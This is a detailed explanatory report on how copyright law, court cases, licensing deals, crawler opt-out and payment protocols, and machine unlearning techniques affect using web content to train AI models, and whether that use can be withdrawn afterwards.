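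For grounding, Szpunar relies less on reservations. A chatbot's provider may infringe a press publisher's right if the chatbot gets around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, or if an answer reuses an article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use. A publisher that wants to keep its articles out of chatbots' answers would therefore be in a stronger position with a paywall than with a robots.txt rule, which a fetcher can ignore.

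### Meta's terms in Norway and Brazil

The right to refuse does little for a publisher that has to give it up to reach its readers. In autumn 2026 Meta announced new business terms, due to take effect on 20 November. The terms would have required news outlets to let Meta's systems view, copy, store and process the content of their own websites, according to Garcia (2026), *Brazilian court bars Meta AI from using news content without publishers' permission*.

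Ten Norwegian media organisations asked the Oslo District Court for a provisional injunction. Meta replied that the terms concerned advertising and business products, not news scraping, as EconoTimes' *Norwegian Publishers Ask Court to Pause Meta Terms Over AI Concerns* (2026) reports. Even if that was Meta's purpose, the terms as Garcia describes them would have given it permission to copy the articles. The court ruled for the media companies on 28 October, according to *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026), a statement from their trade association, MBL.

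Six days later a São Paulo state court granted an injunction to three Brazilian associations of newspapers, broadcasters and magazines. The Straits Times' *Court orders Meta to halt training on Brazilian media content* (2026) reports that the court suspended the disputed terms, barred Meta from penalising outlets that refused them, and set a fine of one million reais a day for non-compliance. Meta also has to stop collecting content from the associations' members for AI training. Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem called the harm "irreversible", which fairly describes what happens once a model has learned from an article.

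The Brazilian order is a precautionary measure and not final, as Jornal Económico's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026) notes. For now, it gives the members something close to opt-in, since Meta needs their consent even if they have never used robots.txt. The Norwegian injunction was also provisional. Neither case is good evidence about outlets that have no dispute with Meta, or about developers that don't control a platform the outlets depend on.

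### Fair use in the United States

In the US, fair use of a copyrighted work needs no permission. US law has no separate exception for text and data mining that a copyright owner can opt out of. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a publisher's refusal to license a song did not count against the rap group 2 Live Crew's claim that its parody was fair use.

If training is fair use, a refusal can't stop it, and if it isn't, the owner can win without having refused. A refusal still makes it much harder for a developer to claim an implied licence, and it may help to show that infringement was wilful, which can raise damages.

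US judges disagreed about training in 2025:

- In February Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool.
- In June Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not.
- Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. Chhabria added that training without permission would often be illegal.

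Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasted the two June rulings with EU law, which has a specific exception for text and data mining. The US judges disagreed partly because the facts of their cases differed. ROSS was building a substitute for the product it copied, whereas the authors who sued Meta failed to prove that its copying would lead to a substitute for their books.

ROSS's case also shows that a refusal may have little legal effect. ROSS asked Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner, for a licence, and Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor. ROSS then got the material through another company. It lost at trial level mainly because its tool would compete with Westlaw, not because of the refusal.

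On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, also held that ROSS's use was not fair. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open. The decision binds trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, but most of the large suits against AI companies are in New York and California.

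Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and PCMag, tried another way to give robots.txt legal force. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt files. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed the claim, comparing robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign. A crawler doesn't need a password or any other permission to get past the file, so there is nothing to circumvent.

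The ruling is consistent with the disclaimer in the protocol's specification, but it does not bind other courts or decide whether OpenAI's copying was fair use. Owners who want the statute's protection would do better with a login or paywall, which at least controls access.

### Britain between opt-in and opt-out

UK copyright law is already opt-in for commercial developers. Its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies works in the UK to train a commercial model needs a licence, whether or not the owner has refused. But a company can train outside the UK. Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes image generators, in London, then dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

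In April 2026, IP Helpdesk (2026), an EU advice service, still described an opt-out as the government's preferred option. That appears to reflect the December 2024 proposal, which the government has shelved. The existing law therefore still applies, and a robots.txt refusal adds little to it.

The best argument for an opt-out is that a stricter law may send training abroad, leaving British copyright owners with neither payment nor a refusal they can enforce. A weaker right could protect them better if it still applied to developers. Supporters also worry about who could afford an opt-in system. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, which concerns EU law, warns of a licensing economy that multinational AI companies would dominate and that would still not solve the problem of creators' consent.

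One argument for opt-in is that it protects owners who hear about AI training late. Under an opt-out, they may lose control of every copy already made. Opt-out also requires owners to know who is using their work, which is why IP Helpdesk treats transparency about training data as essential. Developers object that widespread refusal could make it very hard to build a model lawfully. Nottingham considered that possibility for Europe, imagining that 90% of sites opted out, and said society would then have to decide what it valued more. That seems right, because a rule that works only if most owners don't know about it is a poor substitute for their consent.

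If Britain returns to an opt-out, it could at least state that a late refusal covers copies already stored, which the EU directive leaves unclear.

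## Licensing deals and what happens when they end

A newspaper that refuses AI training in robots.txt has to rely on developers to comply or, in the EU, sue those that don't. If it sells a licence instead, the developer takes on contractual obligations, including any that apply when the permission ends.

Publishers also want licences because AI companies send them few readers. Cloudflare measures how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company sends to a site. Chowdhury (2026) reports in *terms.txt* that by mid-2026 the figure was about five for Google, in the high hundreds for OpenAI and below 2,000 for Anthropic, down from 38,000 a year earlier. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells tools for charging crawlers, and its count misses some visits from apps, but these problems are unlikely to explain so wide a gap between Google and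 the other two.

### What a licence covers

The two sides first have to agree which uses the fee covers. Training, grounding and display (showing the text to users) are separate uses, and an owner can license one and keep the others. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), a licence should name specific uses, such as grounding, fine-tuning and pre-training, instead of relying on general terms.

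How a developer uses a text can also determine how it pays. According to a Boston College law library guide, Cambridge University Press told its authors they might get a lump sum if a developer used their text once to build a model, or continuing royalties if a model retrieved it to answer prompts.

A licence also needs a term, grounds for ending it early and some way for the owner to check compliance. In Terms.Law's *AI and data licensing*, a lawyer describes drafting a deal that lets an image archive periodically inspect the developer's logs of training inputs. The logs should show which pictures the developer trained on, but not whether it kept other copies.

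Vague wording can leave both sides unsure what a license allows. In 2021 Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed US court decisions to Alexi, a Toronto start-up that sold legal memos. The contract allowed use for "internal research purposes" and ruled out commercial or competing uses. Alexi later launched a chatbot that answers customers' legal questions, and Fastcase sued in late 2025.

LawSites' *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026) describes the two sides' readings of the licence. Fastcase argues that research is no longer internal when customers direct it. Alexi replies that only its own software searches the data, and that Fastcase always knew Alexi was selling memos, so "commercial purposes" cannot mean every paid product. Alexi's second point is strong, since a ban on all commercial use would have made the licence nearly worthless to it. But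 Alexi's chatbot also shows customers the full text of decisions, which looks much more like publishing than research. The court scheduled a hearing for 8 July 2026.

### Prices and terms on the public record

The companies in the best-known deals have published very little about them. The table gives what has become public.

| Deal | Content | Price and term |
|---|---|---|
| Casemaker and ROSS (2017) | US court decisions | $900,000 for the database, permanently, and $50,000 a year for updates in renewable three-year terms |
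| Associated Press and OpenAI (2023) | Part of AP's text archive | Price not disclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI (2024) | The Wall Street Journal and other titles | Reportedly $250 million over five years |
| Reddit and Google (2024) | Users' posts | Reportedly about $60 million a year |
| HarperCollins and an unnamed AI company (2024) | Selected older nonfiction books | $5,000 a book for three years |
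| The New York Times and Amazon (2025) | News, recipes and sports coverage | Reportedly $20 million to $25 million a year |

The reported figures come from news coverage, not published contracts. Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI remain confidential, according to eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission*. The terms of the ROSS deal are public only because of a lawsuit. But lawsuits don't always reveal the terms. Fastcase filed its licence with Alexi under seal, and both sides blacked out many pages of their arguments.

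More is known about HarperCollins's deal than the others because the publisher had to ask each author to opt in. The author and HarperCollins split the $5,000 for each book equally. The AI company must limit its model's output to 200 consecutive words or 5% of a book's text, and must not scrape pirate sites, according to the Authors Guild's *HarperCollins AI Licensing Deal*. The Australian Society of Authors' *HarperCollins AI deal* (2024) points out that the 5% limit applies to a single user session, so a user might collect more of a book over several sessions.

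HarperCollins did not name the company, but Bloomberg reported that it was Microsoft. In *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (Publishers Weekly, 2024), Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, said he could hardly recommend a deal to an author without knowing the buyer.

### What remains after the term

When HarperCollins's three-year licence ends, the AI company must renew it or stop using the books for training, fine-tuning and testing. The published accounts of the deal mention no duty to change a model already trained on the books. Gottlieb doubted that a fixed term meant much, because AI can't be "untrained".

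Suppose the company trains a model on a history book in the first year and still sells that model in the fourth, after the licence has lapsed. In the fifth it builds a better model by training the old one further on other text. A promise to stop training on the book probably doesn't prevent this, because the company has not used the book again. The Australian Society of Authors asks why such a company would ever renew. If it wouldn't, then for $2,500 the author has in effect permanently licensed the book for every model trained during the term and for the models built on them. It is also unclear whether the limits on output outlast the licence. If they don't, the author would lose some protection when the licence ends if the model is still in use.

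Owners can ask for more. Ezel's template *AI Training Data License Agreement* requires the developer to stop new use when the licence ends, return or delete its copies within a set number of days and, on request, certify that it has done so. A separate schedule states whether the developer may keep existing models, weights, search indexes and backups. The developer has no right to keep anything the schedule doesn't mention. Because this is a template, it doesn't show whether AI companies accept these terms.

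Developers also have reason to want this settled. According to Terms.Law's *AI and Data Licensing*, when a fixed-term licence expires, they are left with a model trained on data they can no longer claim to have the rights to. A developer might therefore pay extra for an explicit right to keep the model.

The image archive's contract sets three levels of response to a request to remove a picture, and who pays at each level: de-identification, "weighted suppression" and full retraining. De-identification presumably means removing details that link the picture to a person, and suppression probably means making the model less likely to reproduce it. Only retraining would undo past use, and it is so expensive that whether it ever happens probably depends on who has to pay.

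Expiry works much better for grounding than for training, because the developer can delete the newspaper's articles from the index its chatbot searches. Until the deal ends, the developer needs those articles every day, which gives the newspaper a stronger position in renewal talks.

University licences show how hard it is to recover copies that have spread. Publishers sometimes want a university to destroy licensed material when a subscription ends, but researchers may have saved it on their own computers. Even the most restrictive of UC Berkeley's sample clauses commits the university only to reasonable efforts to tell users they must destroy their copies.

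ROSS's 2017 licence for Casemaker's data distinguished the data ROSS already had from later updates. ROSS stopped operating in January 2021, and the legal technology company Clio has since acquired Casemaker's data. In June 2026 ROSS asked Clio to restart the updates, claiming that the contract had renewed automatically and now ran until 2029. Clio says its obligations ended when ROSS stopped paying in 2020. Ambrogi (2026) reports in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead* that Clio went to court in October. Clio asks only for a ruling that it need not supply newer decisions, and doesn't challenge whatever rights ROSS has in the database it already holds. Under the contract as Clio describes it, only ROSS could stop the automatic renewals by giving notice, which is a bad arrangement for an owner who might change its mind.

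### When an owner can end a licence early

Whether an owner can withdraw a licence before it expires depends mainly on whether anyone paid for it. An owner who gives permission for free, by email or by conduct, can usually take it back. In *Parker*, the judge thought that the writer's objection might have ended the search engines' unpaid licence.

An owner who has accepted payment usually can't withdraw consent until the term ends, unless the contract allows an earlier exit. If owners could withdraw at any time, a newspaper could take a developer's money and cancel the next day.

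A serious breach by the other side is the main exception. Under Fastcase's contract with Alexi, either company could end the deal for cause only after giving 30 days' written notice, and only if the other failed to fix the problem. Fastcase gave notice in October 2025 and stopped the daily updates on 3 December. Alexi says the notice was too vague to count. It also claims that Clio, which had just bought Fastcase's parent company, wanted to escape a clause that let any buyer of Alexi purchase the whole archive of decisions. In December the court refused to order Fastcase to resume the updates while the case continued, because it found Alexi's predicted losses too speculative.

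Fastcase wants the licence ended and has also asked the court to order the destruction of trained data and model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio's Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*, which cites Reuters. A breach gives the owner an argument for this remedy that ordinary expiry does not.

Creative Commons licences are free, but their terms make them irrevocable. Suppose the recipe blogger published under one in 2012 and now regrets it. The blogger can take the recipes down or offer new ones on other terms. But anyone who already has a licensed copy can keep using and sharing it as long as they meet the conditions, such as crediting the author, and the people they share it with get the same permission. The blogger therefore lacks even the weakest form of withdrawal, which is stopping new copies.

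Online services often claim similarly permanent rights in their terms of use. ConductAtlas' *Account Deletion Does Not Revoke AI Training License* describes the terms of Luma AI, which makes video and image generators. Under these terms, the company can keep using material that it incorporated into its systems before a user deleted their account.

### Reddit's deletion notices

Reddit's licences come closest to X's requirement to delete posts that their authors have removed. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, licensees must connect to Reddit's Compliance API, which notifies them when users delete posts or comments. eWeek reports that Reddit's agreements with AI companies also bar them from using deleted posts.

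These details come largely from the complaint Reddit filed against Anthropic in San Francisco on 4 June 2025. Reddit says that Anthropic scraped users' posts to train Claude without a licence, and that Anthropic's bots came back more than 100,000 times after the company claimed to have stopped. Reddit argues that without a licence, Anthropic had no way to learn which posts users had deleted.

The argument is sound within its limits, but it also suits Reddit, which charges for the licences that include deletion notices. The terms governing what a licensee must do about a model trained on a post that was later deleted are not public. A notice can lead the licensee to delete its stored copy and keep the post out of the next model, but dealing with the existing model would require a separate promise.

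Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract, unjust enrichment, interference with its servers, interference with its agreements with users, and unfair competition, but not for copyright infringement. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic calls this a "quintessential" copyright claim under other names, and says Reddit had to plead it this way because users, not Reddit, own the copyright in their posts.

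That label matters because US federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that protect rights equivalent to those in copyright. If it overrides Reddit's claims, Reddit loses them, and a platform's terms of use would be of little help against scrapers. If the claims survive, Anthropic can't defend itself with fair use, which is a defence to copyright infringement and not to breach of contract.

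Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court, holding that each claim involved something copyright doesn't cover, such as limits on how and why a visitor may access the site. Her order decided only which court would hear the case, but in it she also wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, notes that this finding rests on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer.

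Anthropic then asked the state court to dismiss the claims on the same ground. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August 2026, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). No ruling appears to have been reported yet.

### Licences that crawlers can read

Private contracts suit a company like Reddit, but a site with 300 recipes is too small to negotiate one. Several projects aim to let sites publish their terms so that crawlers can accept them and pay automatically.

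Really Simple Licensing (RSL) takes its name from RSS. Eckart Walther, a co-creator of RSS, and Doug Leeds, a former chief executive of Ask.com, launched it in September 2025. A site adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms. The owner can allow free use, ask for credit, or charge a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. The founders also set up a collective to negotiate for many publishers at once, as music royalty societies do for songwriters.

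RSL's early supporters included Reddit, Yahoo and Medium, which all have content to sell. At launch, no major AI developer had agreed to pay under it. The training token that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic backed in October 2026 cannot specify a price, so a company can honour it without accepting anyone's RSL terms. An RSL file offers terms but does not itself stop a crawler from taking the page without accepting them.

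Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl, in private testing since July 2025, makes the offer harder to ignore because Cloudflare stands between the crawler and the site. The site owner can allow, charge or block each identified crawler. A crawler that has to pay gets the response "402 Payment Required" with a price, and Cloudflare handles the payment.

A price per crawl is a poor measure of a page's value because one fetched copy can be used in many answers and many training runs. In July 2026 Cloudflare and two smaller companies, Ceramic.ai and You.com, began experimenting with payment when a page appears in an answer. That suits grounding, where the operator can record which pages its product retrieved. Training has no comparable event to count, so a page used only for training would presumably earn nothing.

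Chowdhury's terms.txt, a proposal from September 2026, would let any site set prices without going through a company like Cloudflare. For the recipe blog, the main lines might be:

```
Path: /recipes/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search  allow
Purpose: train-ai  charge 0.002 USD/request
```

A crawler states its purpose and signs each request to prove which company runs it. The blog's server checks the signature, looks up the terms and serves the page, asks for payment or refuses. The server issues a signed receipt that records the company, the purpose, the time and the version of the terms. A blogger who later changed the price or refused training could use the receipts to show which copies each company took under the old terms. In Chowdhury's tests on a single machine, the whole exchange added less than a millisecond to a request.

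The "Unsigned" line is the weak point. Ordinary browsers don't sign their requests, so a site that wants human readers has to serve unsigned ones. A training crawler can therefore get the recipes free by omitting its signature. Setting the line to "challenge" would stop that crawler but also turn away readers, unless the site had another way to recognise them. Chowdhury acknowledges that the system can't force a crawler to sign, but expects the benefits of signing, such as access to paid pages, to attract honest operators.

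A false statement of purpose would also be accepted, just as CommonsDB could accept a signed but false ownership claim. Chowdhury leaves it to contracts to govern what a model does with a page it has lawfully received. A change in the terms would therefore affect the next request, but what happens to copies that crawlers had already collected would depend on what the companies running them had agreed to.

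### Who gets left out

At Chowdhury's example price, a crawler that collected all 300 recipes would owe the blogger 60 cents. The blogger would need 1.25 million paid requests to match what HarperCollins offered an author for one book. The blogger could charge more, but a developer with billions of pages to choose from can easily skip an expensive blog.

Small sites also have less choice about selling. A site on Cloudflare's free plan can ask crawlers for payment, while a publisher that runs its own server "gets a text file", in Chowdhury's words, unless it builds something like terms.txt. Neither can easily charge Google for AI use, because Google uses the same crawler for its search engine, which sends most sites their search visitors.

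Authors depend on their publishers to bargain for them. HarperCollins described its offer to one author, Daniel Kibblesmith, as non-negotiable, according to BGR's *HarperCollins Asks Authors To License Their Books To Train AI Models*. The Authors Guild argues that authors should get most of the money because they, not their publishers, hold the right to license AI training. HarperCollins asked its authors for permission, but the Australian Society of Authors says that some educational publishers reportedly made AI deals without consulting theirs or letting them opt out. Reddit sells access to its users' posts, although the users own the copyright. Under the known terms, users' only control is to delete what they wrote.

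Licensing can shut out small developers as well. Alexi claims that Clio valued Fastcase's archive partly as a "data moat" that would keep rivals from competing. Clio denies that this was why the contract ended. But $900,000 for a database was a large sum for a start-up in 2017, and Google would find it much easier than a start-up like ROSS to comply with a rule that every developer must buy licences.

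## Removing a source from a trained model

A developer that deletes every stored copy of a blogger's recipe, or whose licence to use it expires, still has the model it trained on the recipe. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

### Why a developer can't subtract a page

Training adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. Suppose a soup recipe contributed to step 1,000 of a million. The developer could in principle record that adjustment and subtract it later, but this would not remove the recipe's effect on the 999,000 later steps, because each of them started from weights the recipe had already changed.

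Comparing two models doesn't isolate the recipe's contribution either. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that training takes examples in random order, so two runs on identical data end with different weights.

Some pages do leave a trace that people can test for, because the model has memorised them. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) defines a score for this as the probability that a model gets an example right after training on it, minus the probability after training on the same data without it. If a model completes the recipe's opening line 70% of the time with the recipe in its training data and 5% of the time without it, the score is 0.65. An odd family joke in the recipe would score high, but "Preheat the oven" would score close to zero because thousands of other pages contain the same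 words.

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, ran a practical version of such a test on 10,000 mathematical documents. They gave a model the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each document and had it write the next 256, with ten attempts per document. If any attempt was at least 90% similar to the original, they counted the document as extracted. A model trained on the documents reproduced 1.6% of them, while a model not trained on them reproduced 0.1%, probably because some texts are predictable enough to guess. If a chatbot reproduces a publisher's article word for word, that is therefore strong evidence, though not quite proof, that it was trained on the article.

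Most of a page's influence is more diffuse. The soup recipe, along with thousands of others, may have slightly improved the model's estimates of how long onions take to soften, and no prompt can isolate the blogger's contribution.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Researchers define successful removal by comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Because training involves randomness, they compare the range of models that each procedure might produce.

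Unlearning is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining without the source. Nobody could then tell from the weights which procedure the developer had used.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference, which two numbers limit. For any group of possible models:

- P(unlearning gives a model in the group) ≤ e^ε × P(retraining gives one) + δ
- P(retraining gives a model in the group) ≤ e^ε × P(unlearning gives one) + δ

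The two probabilities may differ by at most a factor of e^ε plus a small allowance, δ. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

Suppose ε = 0.1, so the factor e^ε is about 1.105, and δ = 0.001. Let the group be all models that can recite the soup recipe. If retraining without the recipe produces such a model 1% of the time, unlearning may produce one at most about 1.2% of the time. The second inequality keeps the developer from removing too much. If 99% of retrained models can explain how to make soup, at least 89% of unlearned models must be able to.

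These guarantees are hard to obtain for large models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a research competition, notes that the only known way to unlearn exactly from a deep neural network is to retrain all or part of it. Approximate methods take less computation, but researchers generally don't know their ε and δ. Estimating these values means comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones, and a developer with enough computing power to do that could retrain the original model instead.

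The choice of comparison also limits what an owner can expect, because a model retrained without the blogger's rye bread recipe can still explain how to bake rye bread and might produce a similar recipe. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned from examples that nobody listed. A blogger who withdraws consent is asking for untraining, while a film studio that wants a model to stop drawing its superhero is asking for much more. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still draw something that looks like him.

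A developer that has thrown away its training data faces a further obstacle. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) proves that in some cases the result of retraining can't be determined from the model and the deleted data alone. Suppose two developers have models that reproduce the soup recipe equally well, but one model was trained on the blogger's page alone and the other on the page and three reposts. If both developers retrained without the blogger's page, the first model would no longer be able to reproduce the recipe, but the second still would. An algorithm that receives only the model and the page can't tell the two cases apart, so it can't give the right result in both. A developer may therefore need to keep a detailed record of its training data to remove some of it properly.

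### SISA: retraining only part of the system

Bourtoule and colleagues designed a training method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) that reduces the computation needed for exact unlearning. The developer splits the training data into separate shards and trains one model on each, with no exchange between the models. To answer a question, the system runs every model and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. If an owner withdraws a page, the developer deletes it and retrains only the model for its shard, since no other model used that page.

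With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining one model, or about 5% of the original work. When several deletions arrive together, some may fall in the same shard. A random deletion has a 0.95 chance of missing a particular shard, so the chance that k deletions all miss it is 0.95^k. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.95^k).

| Random deletions | Expected shards to retrain |
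|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 19.1 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

The saving is almost gone by 60 deletions. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the speed-up ends when deletions reach about three times the number of shards.

Slicing reduces retraining time a little more. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in stages and saves the model before each one. If the deleted page arrived at stage 30 of 50, retraining can start from the model saved before stage 30. For a single deletion, this makes retraining up to 1.5 times faster on average, but the developer has to store all the saved versions.

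In tests with 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster, and top-five accuracy (how often the correct label was among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 points. Each model had seen only a twentieth of the photographs, which was too few for a task with a thousand categories. Starting from a model already trained on other data made the loss much smaller, but SISA can't remove the influence of that earlier data.

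Language models need far more data than these image classifiers, so 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the web would probably perform much worse than one trained on all of it. The system would also have to run all 20 to write each word.

Removal is harder for web data because owners withdraw whole sites. If the blogger's 300 recipes were scattered at random, removing them would almost certainly affect every shard. Keeping each site's pages in one shard would avoid this. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. But a repost on another site could still be in a different shard, and the developer would have to find it.

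### Editing a finished model

Because retraining is expensive, most research on removing a source from a language model focuses on editing the finished weights. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) sorts the methods for models that handle both text and images into four families, and methods for text-only models work in much the same ways.

| Family | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Optimisation | Trains the model further, with a goal that pushes it away from the unwanted content |
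| Localisation | Finds the parts of the network most closely tied to the content and edits only those |
| Weight arithmetic | Calculates a change to the weights, for instance from how they move when the model trains on the content, and subtracts it |
| Inference-time | Leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activity while it answers |

The simplest optimisation method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by making the recipe's next word less likely instead of more likely. Because the recipe consists of common words in common patterns, applying the method heavily can damage the model's general use of language. Developers usually add a second goal to maintain the model's performance on text they want to retain.

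Researchers have struggled to agree on whether methods for removing data from a trained model work. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and proposes a common framework, which it uses to compare eight methods on ten measures. In some popular benchmarks, researchers train a model on invented facts, for example about authors who don't exist, and then try to remove them. They can compare the result with a model that was never trained on those facts. Nobody can cheaply build such a comparison model for a real web page, because that would mean repeating the original training without it.

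Many benchmarks also check mainly for exact wording. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this misses much of what a copyright owner cares about. It cites a 2025 finding that a model could pass the standard tests on a copyrighted work and still produce material derived from it, which had also reached the model through sources such as fan fiction.

A more basic problem is that supposedly removed knowledge often returns after further training. This can happen by accident, since companies routinely train models further for new tasks. *BLUR* (2025) found that even harmless, loosely related data could bring back some of what a method had removed. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with several standard methods, including gradient ascent, rapidly recovered the removed knowledge. The study's own method resisted recovery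 better, but not as well as retraining from scratch. Knowledge that returns that quickly was probably still in the model, only harder to reach.

There is some reason for optimism. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) presents a method for removing facts from trained models. The treated models answered only 3% of questions about the removed facts correctly, even after further training on other material. A longer, more deliberate attempt to recover the facts raised the figure on held-out topics to only 15%. The method also preserved the models' general quality, which two older methods in the comparison had trouble doing.

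Recovery tests may also be too harsh. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) argues that further training can add information to a model as well as uncover what was already there, so a fact that reappears may be newly learned. This objection is fair for tests that train on the removed material itself, but weaker for tests like *BLUR*, where the new data didn't contain the answers.

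A newspaper has no good way to confirm a developer's claim to have unlearned its articles, even if the developer is honest about its efforts. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" and should reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of data, measured against retraining without that set. A newspaper could reasonably insist on this definition in a contract.

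### Filters hide a source without removing it

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and filter its output. The filter might block any answer that shares a long run of words with a protected article. Filtering is one obvious way to comply with a licence that caps the length of quotations, as HarperCollins's does.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns what a model learned, from suppression, which concerns what it outputs. Either can succeed without the other. A model retrained without the blogger's recipe might still produce something close to it, and a model whose filter blocks the recipe might still rely on it when answering questions about soup.

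Suppression may be the more useful of the two for an owner mainly worried about losing readers, and it takes effect as soon as the developer switches it on. But Bogen and colleagues think it will always be imperfect. A filter that looks for the article's wording can miss a paraphrase or a translation. The developer also has to keep a copy or a fingerprint of the text the owner wanted deleted, so that the filter can compare answers with it. And if the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

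### FlexOlmo's removable modules

Some developers plan for withdrawal before training starts. FlexOlmo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, has a separate part for each contributor's data.

Shi and colleagues first trained a public model on a trillion tokens of general web text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes it, and trains a new module beside it on the owner's own data, which never leaves the owner's computers. A router later connects the modules and selects which ones process each word. Because the frozen parts never change, everything the model learned from an owner's data stays in that owner's module and its entry in the router. If an owner withdraws, the developer deletes both without retraining the model.

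The researchers simulated seven data owners, whose data included news, computer code, Reddit posts and academic papers. When they removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at most other tasks. In a smaller version with four modules, the combined model averaged 47.8 across eight groups of tests. A conventional model trained on all the data together, with twice the computing power, scored 51.5. One trained with equal computing power on half the data scored 46.3. Planning for withdrawal therefore lowered performance, but not by very much.

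The guarantee has some limits:

- It covers a whole module. A local newspaper whose articles share the news module with a thousand other papers can't leave alone, although retraining that one module would be far cheaper than retraining everything.
- It doesn't cover the public model. Shi and colleagues built that from Common Crawl's data, and a blogger whose recipes are in it has no module to remove.
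- An optional final step tunes the whole router on public text that resembles each owner's data. A faint trace of a departed owner might remain unless the developer repeats that step.

FlexOlmo's design suits a few large owners who contribute under contracts much like the licences publishers now sign. A publisher could demand that its module be removed on the day its licence expires, which would give the fixed term a practical effect. Until then, a little of the owner's text would probably leak. With the mathematics module in place, FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7% of the documents in the extraction test.

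### Apertus and refusals that came late

Most developers who respect robots.txt apply the file that was in force when a crawler fetched the page. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes a family of open models from Swiss public institutions whose developers instead applied newer robots.txt files to old copies before training, to account for refusals made after the pages were crawled.

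One retroactive filter covered the million English websites and the million non-English websites that had contributed the most text to FineWeb and its multilingual successor. It used each site's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers from a page, the filter removed that page from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. So if a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the filter also removed articles that Common Crawl had collected ten years earlier. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

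This goes further than the IETF's draft rules ask, and it shows that developers can apply late refusals to billions of stored pages. But a recipe blog may be too small to make the list of two million sites, so nobody checks its robots.txt. The team also treated a site with no available robots.txt as open, so a site that has gone offline can't refuse.

As a second safeguard, the team used a training method called Goldfish loss to reduce memorisation. It skips a random subset of tokens, about 2% in this case, when scoring the model's predictions. The model is never trained to predict those tokens in that passage, so if it begins to reproduce the text, its output tends to diverge from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that appeared 128 times in training.

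*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) still applies refusals to earlier crawls and extends the filter to web pages with images. But the developers continued training from the first version's finished weights. Those weights had been trained on 15 trillion tokens, and the new training added about 2 trillion for the larger model and 4 trillion for the smaller one. If a newspaper refused in June 2025, the filter can keep its articles out of the new data, but the old weights had already been trained on them.

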